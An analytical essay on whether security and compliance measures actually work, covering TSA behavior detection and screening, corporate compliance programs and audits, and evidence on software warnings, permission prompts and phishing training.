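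Detection that is "slightly better than chance" is of little use when attackers are rare. About 1.3 billion people went through checkpoints at the SPOT airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Suppose, for illustration, that 13 of them had been planning an attack and that officers picked out one passenger in 10,000. If the officers had chosen at random, their chance of stopping at least one of the 13 would have been about one in 770. If they had been ten times better than chance, far better than the research suggests, their chance would have been about one in 77.

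A DHS study published in April 2011 compared passengers whom officers chose by the SPOT signs with passengers chosen at random. It found that SPOT identified substantially more "high-risk" people, such as travelers with fraudulent documents. This was the right kind of comparison, but the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, so they may have looked harder at the others. The study also started with 24 airports and added 18 more than seven months later because it was running short of data, although the mix of travelers changes with the seasons. DHS's research arm considered these limitations minimal. GAO disagreed, with good reason. Even a flawless study of this design would not have shown that SPOT finds people with bombs, because it counted outcomes such as finding fraudulent documents.

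GAO recommended that the TSA limit spending on the program until it had valid evidence. DHS refused, partly because it disputed GAO's analysis of the behavioral signs. Congress then withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency produced its evidence. The TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and eventually submitted 178 sources to support them. In July 2017, GAO reported that 175 of the 178 were not valid evidence for the signs they were cited for. The other three supported 8 of the 36 signs, leaving 28 with no valid evidence.

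These findings don't prove that SPOT never stopped anyone. The laboratory studies tested lying in general, and someone about to blow up an aircraft may behave differently from a volunteer in an experiment. The auditors established that the TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT without knowing whether it worked. In fiscal year 2017, the agency ended the separate program and moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening, which it could test.

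### The attackers who never come

The strongest defence of airport screening is that its main benefit is deterrence, which catch rates don't measure because attackers who expect to be caught don't try. Schneier had accepted a version of this argument, although he mocked checkpoints. In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015), he quotes his own 2008 argument that screeners "don't have to be perfect; they just have to be good enough". Anyone caught with a gun faces the police, so no one will plan an attack that depends on getting one through if there is a decent chance of being caught.

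He thought this defence no longer held after the 2015 results, because at a 95% failure rate you can build such a plot. Suppose a plot needs four people to bring in a weapon each. If screeners catch half of all weapons, all four people get through about 6% of the time. At the catch rate in the 2015 tests, all four get through 84% of the time.

However, an attacker is deterred by the catch rate he believes in, and before June 2015 he had no way of knowing that the real one might be so low. A checkpoint that finds very little may therefore still protect passengers as theater, as long as attackers believe it works. Pictures of watching eyes seem to have deterred bicycle thieves in the same way. But one leak to a television network can end this protection, and a patient group could test the checkpoint itself by sending people through with harmless versions of what it means to carry. The need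 to keep attackers fooled also gives an agency a respectable reason to keep bad results secret, which shields it from pressure to improve.

Screening may deter people, but hardly anyone has tried to find out whether it does. In 2017 GAO reported that the TSA did not measure the deterrent effect of any of its security measures, including air marshals. These armed officers travel on selected flights, cost about $800 million a year and are supposed to contribute mainly through deterrence. Officials pointed out that no one had hijacked an American airliner since 2002. But cockpit doors and passengers' willingness to fight back had also changed, among other things, and the officials had no evidence of how much each change had contributed.

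Stronger evidence came from an online al-Qaeda magazine, which in 2014 advised would-be attackers to avoid airports that had a particular security measure. This shows that someone at the magazine had noticed the measure and thought it worth avoiding. It doesn't show that the measure prevented any attack, since the advice was to go to a different airport.

Better evidence about deterrence is possible. Researchers at a university center that DHS funds suggested letting covert testers choose their own method of attack and seeing which security measures they avoid. GAO proposed simulations in which people play the attacker and decide whether to go ahead. Records of real plots would also help if they showed that captured plotters had dropped a target because of a specific check. All of these would be imperfect, since paid testers may not act like terrorists, but unlike the years without a hijacking,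 any of them could provide evidence that TSA screening doesn't deter attackers. A TSA office asked for money to study deterrence in fiscal year 2017, but the request was on hold for lack of funds.

### The cockpit door

After September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors that stay locked during flight. Even severe critics of the checkpoints tend to think these work. The door keeps a hijacker from the controls whatever he has brought on board, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything. It stays just as strong over thousands of flights, and an engineer can test it by trying to break it down.

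In a 2008 cost-benefit study, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared hardened cockpit doors with air marshals. The doors cost roughly $40 million a year and saved an estimated 50 lives a year, or about $800,000 per life. The marshals cost roughly $900 million a year and saved an estimated 5 lives a year, or about $180 million per life. American regulators at the time were generally prepared to spend between $1 million and $10 million to save a life, so by that standard the doors were well worth the money and the marshals were far too expensive.

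The 55 lives saved are an estimate based on assumptions about how often terrorists would otherwise attack and how much each measure reduces the risk. Both assumptions are debatable, but the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the figures. If attacks were ten times rarer than Stewart and Mueller assumed, the doors would still cost far less per life saved, at $8 million compared with $1.8 billion for the marshals. To match the original estimate for the doors, the marshals would have to save 1,125 lives a year. Deterrence on that scale is conceivable, but the claim would need evidence.

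Locked cockpit doors don't protect against a bomb in the cabin or the hold, and they can also keep out the crew. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. A full assessment of the doors has to include those deaths. The TSA could not make a full assessment of its security system as a whole. It had a computer model for comparing some of its measures, but GAO found that the model left out cockpit doors and air marshals, and that the agency had stopped using it to compare costs.

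### Shoes

In December 2001 a passenger tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight to the United States, and some years later the TSA began making travelers take theirs off. The rule could plausibly prevent harm, because X-ray operators could look inside the shoes, though critics have long treated it as a prime example of security theater. The delay was short for each person, but every 100 million passengers who lost 20 seconds lost about 556,000 hours in total.

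DHS dropped the rule on July 8, 2025, to "increase hospitality for travelers" and shorten the queues, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). The department said that security would not suffer, because newer technology and the other layers of screening would make up for the change, but it did not concede that the rule had been useless.

The inspector general's covert testers found that the TSA's scanners could not effectively screen shoes. The inspector general considered this urgent enough to send a rare "Seven-Day Letter" to Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security. According to CBS News, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of whom ran the TSA. The TSA, which would have to fix the problem, therefore could not properly discuss it with the auditors. Noem testified under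 oath that all of the audit's recommendations had been carried out, but the inspector general wrote in a memo of March 4, 2026, that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this.

Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded in April 2026 that the TSA bring the rule back at once. The audit supports her claim of a security gap, since the scanner can't image the inside of shoes as an X-ray machine can. It doesn't show how many attackers would use the gap, or whether closing it is worth half a million hours for every 100 million passengers. A better scanner might close it in much less time. But DHS had told the public that dropping the rule would not affect security, and its own watchdog's tests suggested that it would.

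## When is a corporate compliance program more than paper?

Covert testers can carry a mock bomb through an airport, but they can't easily plant a bribe in a sales office to see who reports it. Prosecutors and judges therefore assess a company's compliance program mainly from what the company shows them. A typical program has a written code of conduct, training, monitoring, a way to report misconduct and a senior manager in charge. A company can have all of these and still break the law routinely, and it may benefit from the program anyway because American law rewards companies for having one.

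### What a program is worth to a company

Under federal sentencing guidelines that date from 1991, a judge sentencing a company multiplies a base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how blameworthy the company is. An effective compliance program takes three points off the company's blame score. A company with nothing else for or against it has five points, which puts the multiplier between 1 and 2. The program would lower its score to two points and the multiplier to between 0.4 and 0.8. On a base fine of $10 million, that would save the company between $6 million and $12 million.

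Only two companies got this discount in court between 1994 and 2001, according to law professor Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Krawiec explains that most of the companies judges sentenced were small. They often couldn't afford a program, and couldn't have claimed the discount anyway because their senior managers had taken part in the crime. Large companies usually negotiate a settlement or a plea, and their programs count in the negotiations.

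A program can also help a company avoid charges altogether. In April 2012 Garth Peterson, a former managing director at Morgan Stanley, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal controls, in a scheme that gave him and a Chinese official a secret stake in a Shanghai building. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the bank. Its reasons included the bank's monitoring, its cooperation and its training, although the training had not stopped Peterson. Morgan Stanley had trained him in anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him to obey it at least 35 times.

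Leniency of this kind is now general policy, except in antitrust cases. The Justice Department announced the rules on March 10, 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*, prosecutors will decline to charge companies that disclose misconduct, cooperate and put things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Putting things right still includes running an effective compliance program based on the company's risks, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

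An early proposal for the 1991 guidelines would have set fines by the harm a crime did and the odds of catching it, with no credit for compliance programs. A program would then have helped a company only if it reduced the company's crimes or the harm they did. The drafters dropped this idea because they couldn't reliably measure the harm or the odds. Business groups lobbied hard for credit for programs instead. According to Krawiec, some in the compliance business called the guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991". The final list of required program features closely resembled promises that 55 defense contractors had made in the 1980s, after a scandal over fraud and kickbacks.

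### Krawiec's case against cosmetic compliance

Krawiec argues that reducing penalties for companies with compliance programs rewards them for looking compliant, which she calls cosmetic compliance. The outward signs of a good program are easy to copy, and a judge or regulator looking back after a crime will struggle to tell whether the program worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the signs, keep the profits and pay a smaller penalty if it is caught.

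The sentencing guidelines state that a program's failure to prevent a crime does not by itself show that the program was ineffective. This is fair, since even a good program will miss some offenders. But a prosecutor who wants to show that a program was useless then needs evidence beyond the crime itself, and the company controls most of that evidence.

Honest companies also pay for the arrangement. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent crime. But even a well-run large company will have an occasional offender, and it may face a harsher penalty if its program is less extensive than its competitors'. So it buys more training and longer codes, whether or not they prevent anything. Lawyers and consultants have an interest in encouraging this. The law defines an effective program only vaguely, so they fill in the details, and Krawiec says they have turned scattered court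 decisions into supposed necessities for their clients.

Her argument would be much weaker if the standard programs worked, so she reviewed the evidence. More than 90% of Fortune 500 companies said they had an ethics code, but studies disagreed about whether codes changed anyone's behavior. In one of the more thorough studies, published in 2001, Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. They could not give specific instances of the code changing what they did, and some had never looked at it. Schwartz relied on what employees told him, and they may not notice when a rule has shaped their habits.

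Krawiec found only three large studies of the fuller programs that the guidelines recommend, and none showed that the programs deterred crime. One compared the codes of 485 corporations with the actions four federal agencies brought against them from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. The most recent, by Marie McKendall and two colleagues, tracked violations of workplace safety law. Companies with more of the recommended features committed no fewer violations, and more willful and repeated ones. The researchers suspected that managers were using the programs as cover. That is possible, but a company that inspectors keep catching also has more reason to set up a program. With so few studies, Krawiec's evidence is better support for doubting the discount than for claiming that all such programs fail.

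### Decoupling and the ritual of audit

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explain why a policy can differ from the work it describes without anyone planning a fraud. They argue that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that an organization without them looks negligent or irrational. But the expected structure often fits the work badly. Following it to the letter would slow the work, and rejecting it would damage the organization's reputation. Many organizations therefore adopt the structure but keep working as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

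Decoupling lasts only if nobody examines it too closely. Meyer and Rowan observe that organizations tend to avoid inspecting their own results and instead count things that are easier to defend. A hospital, for example, reports how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured. Managers and outsiders assume in good faith that people are doing their jobs. Most of the time they are, which is one reason decoupling is so stable.

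Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often fail to expose decoupling. Auditing in Britain had grown hugely and spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not watch surgeons or teachers at work, and often could not have judged their work anyway, so they checked the organization's own system of control. A hospital passed if it had a procedure for reviewing its operations and had records showing that staff had followed it. Power called audits "rituals of verification" in his subtitle because they reassure people that someone has checked, even when nobody has checked the thing those people care about.

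Power saw two ways an audit can go wrong. In one, an organization sets up a small department to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In the other, people spend their time producing whatever the auditors can count. The second kind of audit changes what people do, so it isn't empty, but it may make their work worse.

### When judges accept the symbol

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, thought companies could change what the law means. American civil rights laws forbid discrimination but don't spell out what an employer must do to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, which Edelman called symbolic structures because they signal attention to the law whether or not they work. Once most large employers had these structures, personnel managers and lawyers came to equate having them with compliance.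 The lawyers then made that argument in court, often to judges who had led organizations or represented large ones. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) calls this process "legal endogeneity" because the law's meaning comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to govern.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined how judges' deference to employers' compliance structures was related to who won discrimination cases. It used a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Trained law students coded how the judges treated 45 kinds of structure. They recorded deference when a judge used a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the structure was adequate or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

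In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case, the court deferred to an employer's complaint procedure despite its flaws. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her, and the employer pointed to the procedure in its defense. It required her to complain first to that same supervisor and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do". By contrast, in a 1986 case, a woman won against a Mississippi power company that said it had refused her a promotion because of its rule against nepotism. The judge found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, that it hadn't mentioned the rule until she complained, and that her promotion would not have broken it.

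Employees won at least something in 43% of the cases. Each structure that a judge accepted without proper examination was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. An employee with an even chance would have dropped to about 25%, compared with about 23% if the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate. An unexamined structure was therefore almost as useful to an employer as an approved one, and judges accepted nearly twice as many structures unexamined as they examined and approved.

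A judge who has already decided for the employer may cite its policies as an afterthought, and Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out because they had only the written opinions. But the pattern holds when they compare opinions by the same judge, and it is stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favor employees more. It also holds when an employer asks the court to dismiss a claim of intentional discrimination before trial. Judges aren't allowed to draw inferences against the employee at that stage, so Krieger and colleagues think those who do are probably unaware of it.

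These checks don't rule out another explanation. A judge may have little reason to examine a grievance procedure closely if the rest of the employee's case is weak, and weak cases lose, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the outcome in *Leopold* did not depend on a judge overlooking the flaws in a procedure, and an employer's lawyer who read the case would have had little reason to recommend a better procedure.

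### The Justice Department's questions

Prosecutors have had a more demanding set of questions since 2017, when the U.S. Department of Justice's Criminal Division first published its guidance on judging compliance programs (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, 2024). The latest version, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, came out in September 2024. Prosecutors were still using it in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. They ask its three main questions about the program both at the time of the offense and at the time they decide whether to charge.

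Prosecutors first ask whether the program is well designed. A company should be able to say which crimes are most likely in its line of business and show that it spends most effort on those. If it sells to foreign governments through local agents, for example, prosecutors will want to know why it needs each agent, what the agent does and whether the payment is normal for that work. They ask whether employees have used the reporting hotline, and whether the company has tested it by following a report from start to finish. They also ask whether gatekeepers, the employees who must approve a payment or certify a document, know what misconduct to look for and when to pass a concern to someone else, since their approval otherwise means little.

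Prosecutors then ask whether the company applies the program in good faith and gives it enough resources and authority to work. They look at whether senior managers follow the rules themselves, whether compliance staff can take a problem directly to the board, and whether the company uses pay and discipline to encourage good conduct. JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Its Corporate Compliance Programs Guidance* interprets the 2024 version to mean that prosecutors expect compliance staff to have roughly the same resources as other key departments. A company that uses advanced software to find customers but only a spreadsheet to detect bribes would have to explain the difference.

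The last question is whether the program works in practice. Prosecutors consider how the company found the misconduct, how well it investigated, whether it identified the root cause and what it changed afterwards. They may give credit to a program that focused on the largest risks, even if it missed an offense. In deciding whether a company needs an outside monitor, they also consider whether it has tested its improvements to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct.

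The 2024 version added questions about artificial intelligence, both in the company's business and in its compliance work. Prosecutors ask how the company assesses the risk that AI will lead it to break the law, how it guards against deliberate misuse by insiders, and whether controls limit the technology to its intended purpose. They also ask how the company monitors the AI's trustworthiness, who is accountable for its use, and what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess it. To answer the last question, a company has to know how well people make the same decision, so saying that a person is involved isn't enough.

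These questions come much closer to testing whether a program works than a judge does by accepting any reasonable policy. They cover the harm the program should prevent, the testing of at least some controls, and the company's response to failures. But prosecutors ask them after a crime has come to light, and the company's own lawyers assemble most of the answers. The department says its list is neither a checklist nor a formula, which makes the test harder to game but also makes it harder for outsiders to know how strictly a prosecutor applied it. The company also doesn't have to show that the program reduced misconduct.

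### Counting who finished the course

Hui Chen helped write the 2017 version as the Justice Department's compliance expert. The next year she and Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, argued in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* that many companies still couldn't tell whether their programs worked because they measured the wrong things. Their main example was training, where companies commonly report the share of employees who completed a course and treat a high figure as a sign that the training works.

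A training completion rate includes both the employee who leaves the video running during lunch and the one who learns to recognize a bribe, and it doesn't measure whether either behaved differently afterwards. The rate also tends toward 100% regardless of the course's quality, because managers can order people to finish the course. Chen and Soltes want companies to choose a measure that fits the purpose of each part of the program. The completion rate is still useful for finding people who have had no training.

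The department also asks the harder question of whether the company has evaluated how training affects "employee behavior or operations". A company with many sales offices could test this fairly cheaply by training a randomly chosen half of them in the spring and the rest in the autumn, and having auditors look for improper gifts and payments in both groups over the summer. If the auditors found just as many in the trained offices, the course would have failed to reduce them, even if every employee there had completed it.

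### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo had most of the standard parts of a compliance program. The bank forbade employees to open accounts that customers hadn't asked for, trained them in ethics and ran a hotline for complaints. It also set aggressive sales targets for branch employees, and many met them by opening accounts in customers' names without permission.

In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported in an order that Wells Fargo's own analysis had found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorized. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales practices. The bureau and two other authorities imposed penalties totaling $185 million. In February 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations, and admitted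 that top managers in its retail business had known about the practices as early as 2002.

The bank dismissed 5,300 people, which suggests that its compliance program was not only for show. But the bank enforced its rules against individuals while keeping the targets that gave the next employee the same reason to cheat. An auditor who counted investigations and dismissals would have seen an active compliance department and missed the incentive to cheat.

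The monitoring was also very narrow. In its 2020 charges against former executives, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, alleged that the bank had for a time investigated only employees whose suspicious activity put them in the top 0.01%, and later the top 0.05%. Among 100,000 employees, those thresholds would pick out ten and fifty people. Such high thresholds keep the number of cases manageable, but they also make that number almost useless for judging how common the misconduct is.

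The department's question about good faith and resources would have been the hardest of the three for the bank to answer. Its code and training could have looked well designed to a visitor. The sales targets were not part of the compliance program, so an examiner who read only the program's documents could have missed them.

### When a symbol becomes real

A compliance program adopted for show may still change the company later. The policy gives employees something to cite when a manager breaks it. The company has to hire people to run the program, and some of them will take the job seriously. Customers, unions and courts can hold the company to its written commitments. *Working Law*, Edelman's 2016 book on symbolic structures, allows for this possibility, and a review of it, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), asks when such structures might be effective.

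Research on workplace diversity offers part of the answer. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) combined federal data on the staff of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of which diversity measures each had adopted and when. This let them track the share of women and minorities in management after each measure was adopted. According to Krieger and colleagues' summary, measures increased that share when they set concrete goals and someone would hold the organization accountable for meeting them. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little, and some may have done harm. Employers chose their own measures, so those that accepted firm goals may have been more willing to change from the start.

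Outside pressure seems to matter as well. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through on commitments to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

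This is a problem for prosecutors, who mostly deal with companies that have already broken the law and promise reform to avoid a charge. If Short and Toffel's results on air pollution also apply to bribery and fraud, companies are least likely to keep such promises, and close supervision afterwards matters more than how good the new program looks at settlement.

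## Which software security warnings and rules change what happens?

Browsers and operating systems can record how people respond to warnings, so software makers can study warnings on a scale that airport auditors could not. One of the first measures they studied was much like an agent's approval prompt.

### Windows Vista's prompts

Windows Vista, released to the public in January 2007, had a feature called User Account Control that asked for permission before a program changed the system. About three-quarters of Windows machines outside large organizations had a single account with full administrator rights, according to *User Account Control*, by Ben Fathi, the Microsoft vice president who ran development of the core of Windows. Any program the owner ran, including a virus, could therefore turn off the firewall. Under Vista, programs started with ordinary rights. If a program needed more,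 Windows asked the user for approval on a protected screen, where malware could not fake the request.

Fathi published Microsoft's data on the prompts in October 2008. In Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, measured from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours. They approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after the first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit.

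The approval rate isn't enough to settle that, because many prompts appeared after the user had just asked the computer to do something. The 13% figure is stronger evidence against the prompts, because someone who doesn't know why a prompt has appeared can hardly judge whether to refuse it.

But the prompts also seem to have changed the software. Programmers had long assumed that their programs would run with administrator rights, which the programs often didn't need. Once the prompts began interrupting customers, software makers had a reason to rewrite these programs. By August 2008 the number of programs and tasks that caused prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149, a drop of 78%, and the share of sessions with a prompt had fallen from 50% to 33%. *User Account Control*, another Microsoft article also titled that, says one purpose of the feature was to help developers write software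 that runs with ordinary rights.

A catch rate doesn't measure this benefit. A program that runs with ordinary rights can do less damage if an attacker takes it over, even if the computer's user approves every prompt without reading it. But Microsoft had no comparison group, and Fathi notes that people install less software as a machine ages, which would have reduced the prompts anyway. The number of people using Vista was also growing, which should have raised the count of programs. The pressure on software makers probably explains a good part of the fall, but how much is unknown.

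Microsoft was slower than other software makers to fix its own programs. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Windows components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts at first and 29 after the update, partly because other companies had cut theirs.

Windows 7 replaced Vista in 2009 and kept User Account Control in a milder form. Administrators could choose when Windows would ask, and by default people with ordinary accounts could install official updates and drivers without a prompt, according to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reported that Microsoft promised users 29% fewer prompts. Microsoft also redesigned the prompt to show where a file came from and whether its publisher could be verified. In Microsoft's own tests of new designs, 83% of participants could explain why they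 were seeing the prompt. These tests measured understanding, and people who understand a prompt may still approve the wrong program.

### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

Before a browser sends private data to a website, it checks the site's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. If the check fails, someone may be intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set up the server badly. The browser usually can't tell an attack from a mistake, so it shows a warning and lets the user decide whether to continue.

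In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) had 100 people look up information on websites that set off such warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) report the results in *Alice in Warningland*. When the site was the participant's own bank, 90% clicked through the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, compared with 55% in Firefox 3. When it was a university library, where an eavesdropper would learn little, 95% clicked through in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3. Firefox 2 showed its warning in a small dialog box, while the one in Firefox 3 filled the page and took several clicks to get past.

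Sunshine and colleagues also tested warnings of their own design, which did better than those in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. According to a summary by the Bristol Cryptography Blog (2016), they still concluded that the average user doesn't understand the danger and that the browser should decide in most cases.

Being in a laboratory study probably made people less careful. When another team repeated the experiment with a more representative sample, 80% clicked through in Firefox and 72% in Internet Explorer, but 46% of the participants said they had done so because they felt safe in the study or wanted to finish the task. In an earlier experiment with Internet Explorer 7, some people logged in to their own bank accounts and others played a role with fake passwords. Overall, 53% of participants clicked through, compared with 36% of those using their real passwords.

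### Twenty-five million warnings

Akhawe and Felt measured how often people clicked through each kind of warning on their own computers, using data from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it. The data covered 25,405,944 warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site that spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
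| Phishing site, which imitates a real one to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two rows come close to measuring a catch rate, because both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list kept by Google, and nearly every site on it was dangerous. Users turned back at 77% to 93% of these warnings, so the warnings prevented about that share of the visits, apart from any that people later made by another route. This is strong evidence against the view that people ignore every security message.

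The last row is harder to interpret because many certificate warnings are false alarms. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research which found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false warning because of the sites' own mistakes. A person who clicks through to a familiar site with an expired certificate may have made the right decision. Nobody counted how many of the Chrome warnings concerned real attacks, so the 70.2% figure, like the approval rate for an agent's prompts, doesn't show how often people decided wrongly.

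The 37-point gap between the two browsers also overstates the effect of design. Chrome did not open certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, when their certificates failed, so its users had no chance to heed a warning there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

Firefox also saved exceptions, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site but visits a second faulty site nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%, although she has behaved the same way.

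### Which features mattered

Extra clicks seem to have made little difference. Chrome's designers hid the way past the malware warning behind a second click, which they expected to be a strong deterrent, but people got past it more often than they got past Firefox's one-click warning. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users make one decision when they see a warning and that extra steps rarely change it.

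Wording and appearance probably mattered. Firefox's certificate warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. But the field study compared whole browsers, which had different users, so it can't isolate the effect of the picture.

Better evidence supports stating the specific problem in a warning's main text. Chrome did so, and its users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox gave the reason in a later dialog box, and the type of error made little difference to how often its users clicked through. Users rarely looked for more information, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings and "Technical Details" on none of the 10,976 that Firefox recorded.

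People also decided quickly. Of those who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Users were fastest and most likely to click through when they saw the most common type of error. This could be because repetition wears down attention, or because people had learned that the most common errors were harmless.

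Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning because so many people ignored it, according to the Bristol Cryptography Blog. Its engineers also tried to reduce false alarms. Felt's slides on that work, *Improving SSL warnings*, list harmless causes such as a wrong computer clock, antivirus software, and public Wi-Fi login pages. Her first goal was to "warn only when under attack", ahead of getting users to understand the warnings or obey them.

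### Android asks at installation, then at the moment of use

Before installing an app, users of early Android phones saw a list of everything it would be able to do, such as read the address book or send text messages, and could either accept the whole list or cancel the installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people used this list. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without revealing that the study was about security.

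In each group, about 17% of people paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the permissions list existed. Two of them had noticed a page of text but took it for legal terms, which they never read. Three others volunteered that they used to look at the permissions but had stopped. About 90% of apps asked for some permission, so the list gave people little reason to think any one app was unusual.

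Reading the list didn't help much either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3% got all three right. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

Felt and colleagues did not conclude that the list was useless. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. More than 70% of the survey respondents had read reviews before their last installation, so a careful minority could warn others by complaining about an app in a review. As with Vista, some of the benefit may have reached people who never looked at the permissions. That would depend on careful users writing reviews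 that others understood, and the researchers did not measure how often this happened.

In 2015 Google changed Android so that apps would ask for sensitive permissions while in use. A person who taps the camera button in a messaging app now sees a request to use the camera, which is easier to judge than the same item in a list, and can refuse it and keep the app. Cao (2020) studied the newer requests in the field, using an app that recorded the decisions of 1,780 participants in ten countries over 30 days. The study also looked at whether people had expected an app to request each permission. Expectation is a reasonable measure because no single answer about whether an app should know a person's location is correct for everyone. For the same reason, the refusal rate can't be used to measure how often people catch bad requests.

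### What repetition does to attention

Habituation, the loss of attention to repeated warnings, is partly a result of how brains work. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured people's brain activity as they viewed security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition.

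The researchers also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which changed their appearance each time. Brain activity fell less with these than with ordinary warnings, and the mouse-tracking results were consistent with this. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues extended the experiment over a five-day workweek and added eye tracking. The changing warnings kept their advantage through all five days.

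*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-week field experiment on permission warnings. People became much less likely to heed the warnings over that time. When the warnings changed in appearance, adherence fell more slowly and was still high at the end. The experiment is a more useful test of people's decisions than brain activity, which can drop just because familiar things take less effort to recognize.

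Changing a warning's appearance had a useful but limited effect. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the BYU Marriott School of Business, reports that slight changes helped people heed warnings "20 percent more of the time". A new border or color can get someone to look again, but it gives them no new information about the danger. It may also make people waste time heeding false alarms for longer. Researchers have since looked for the same decline in attention among people who approve agents' actions.

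### Phishing training under a proper test

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services recommends that medium and large healthcare organizations do this every month, in addition to annual security training. Insurers and regulators often require such practices, although there is little public evidence that they work, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*.

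UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, tested its phishing training with a randomized comparison, which most companies never do for their compliance training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees. The hospital had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. When they clicked on a link in an email, employees in four of the groups received different kinds of lesson, and those in the fifth saw only an error page.

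Trained employees clicked on about 17 fewer of every 1,000 emails than the untrained group did. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but it is small compared with the effect of the email itself. A message about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. A company that sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June would see its click rate fall by 29 percentage points even if it had trained nobody. A falling click rate is therefore weak evidence for a training program unless there is an untrained group for comparison.

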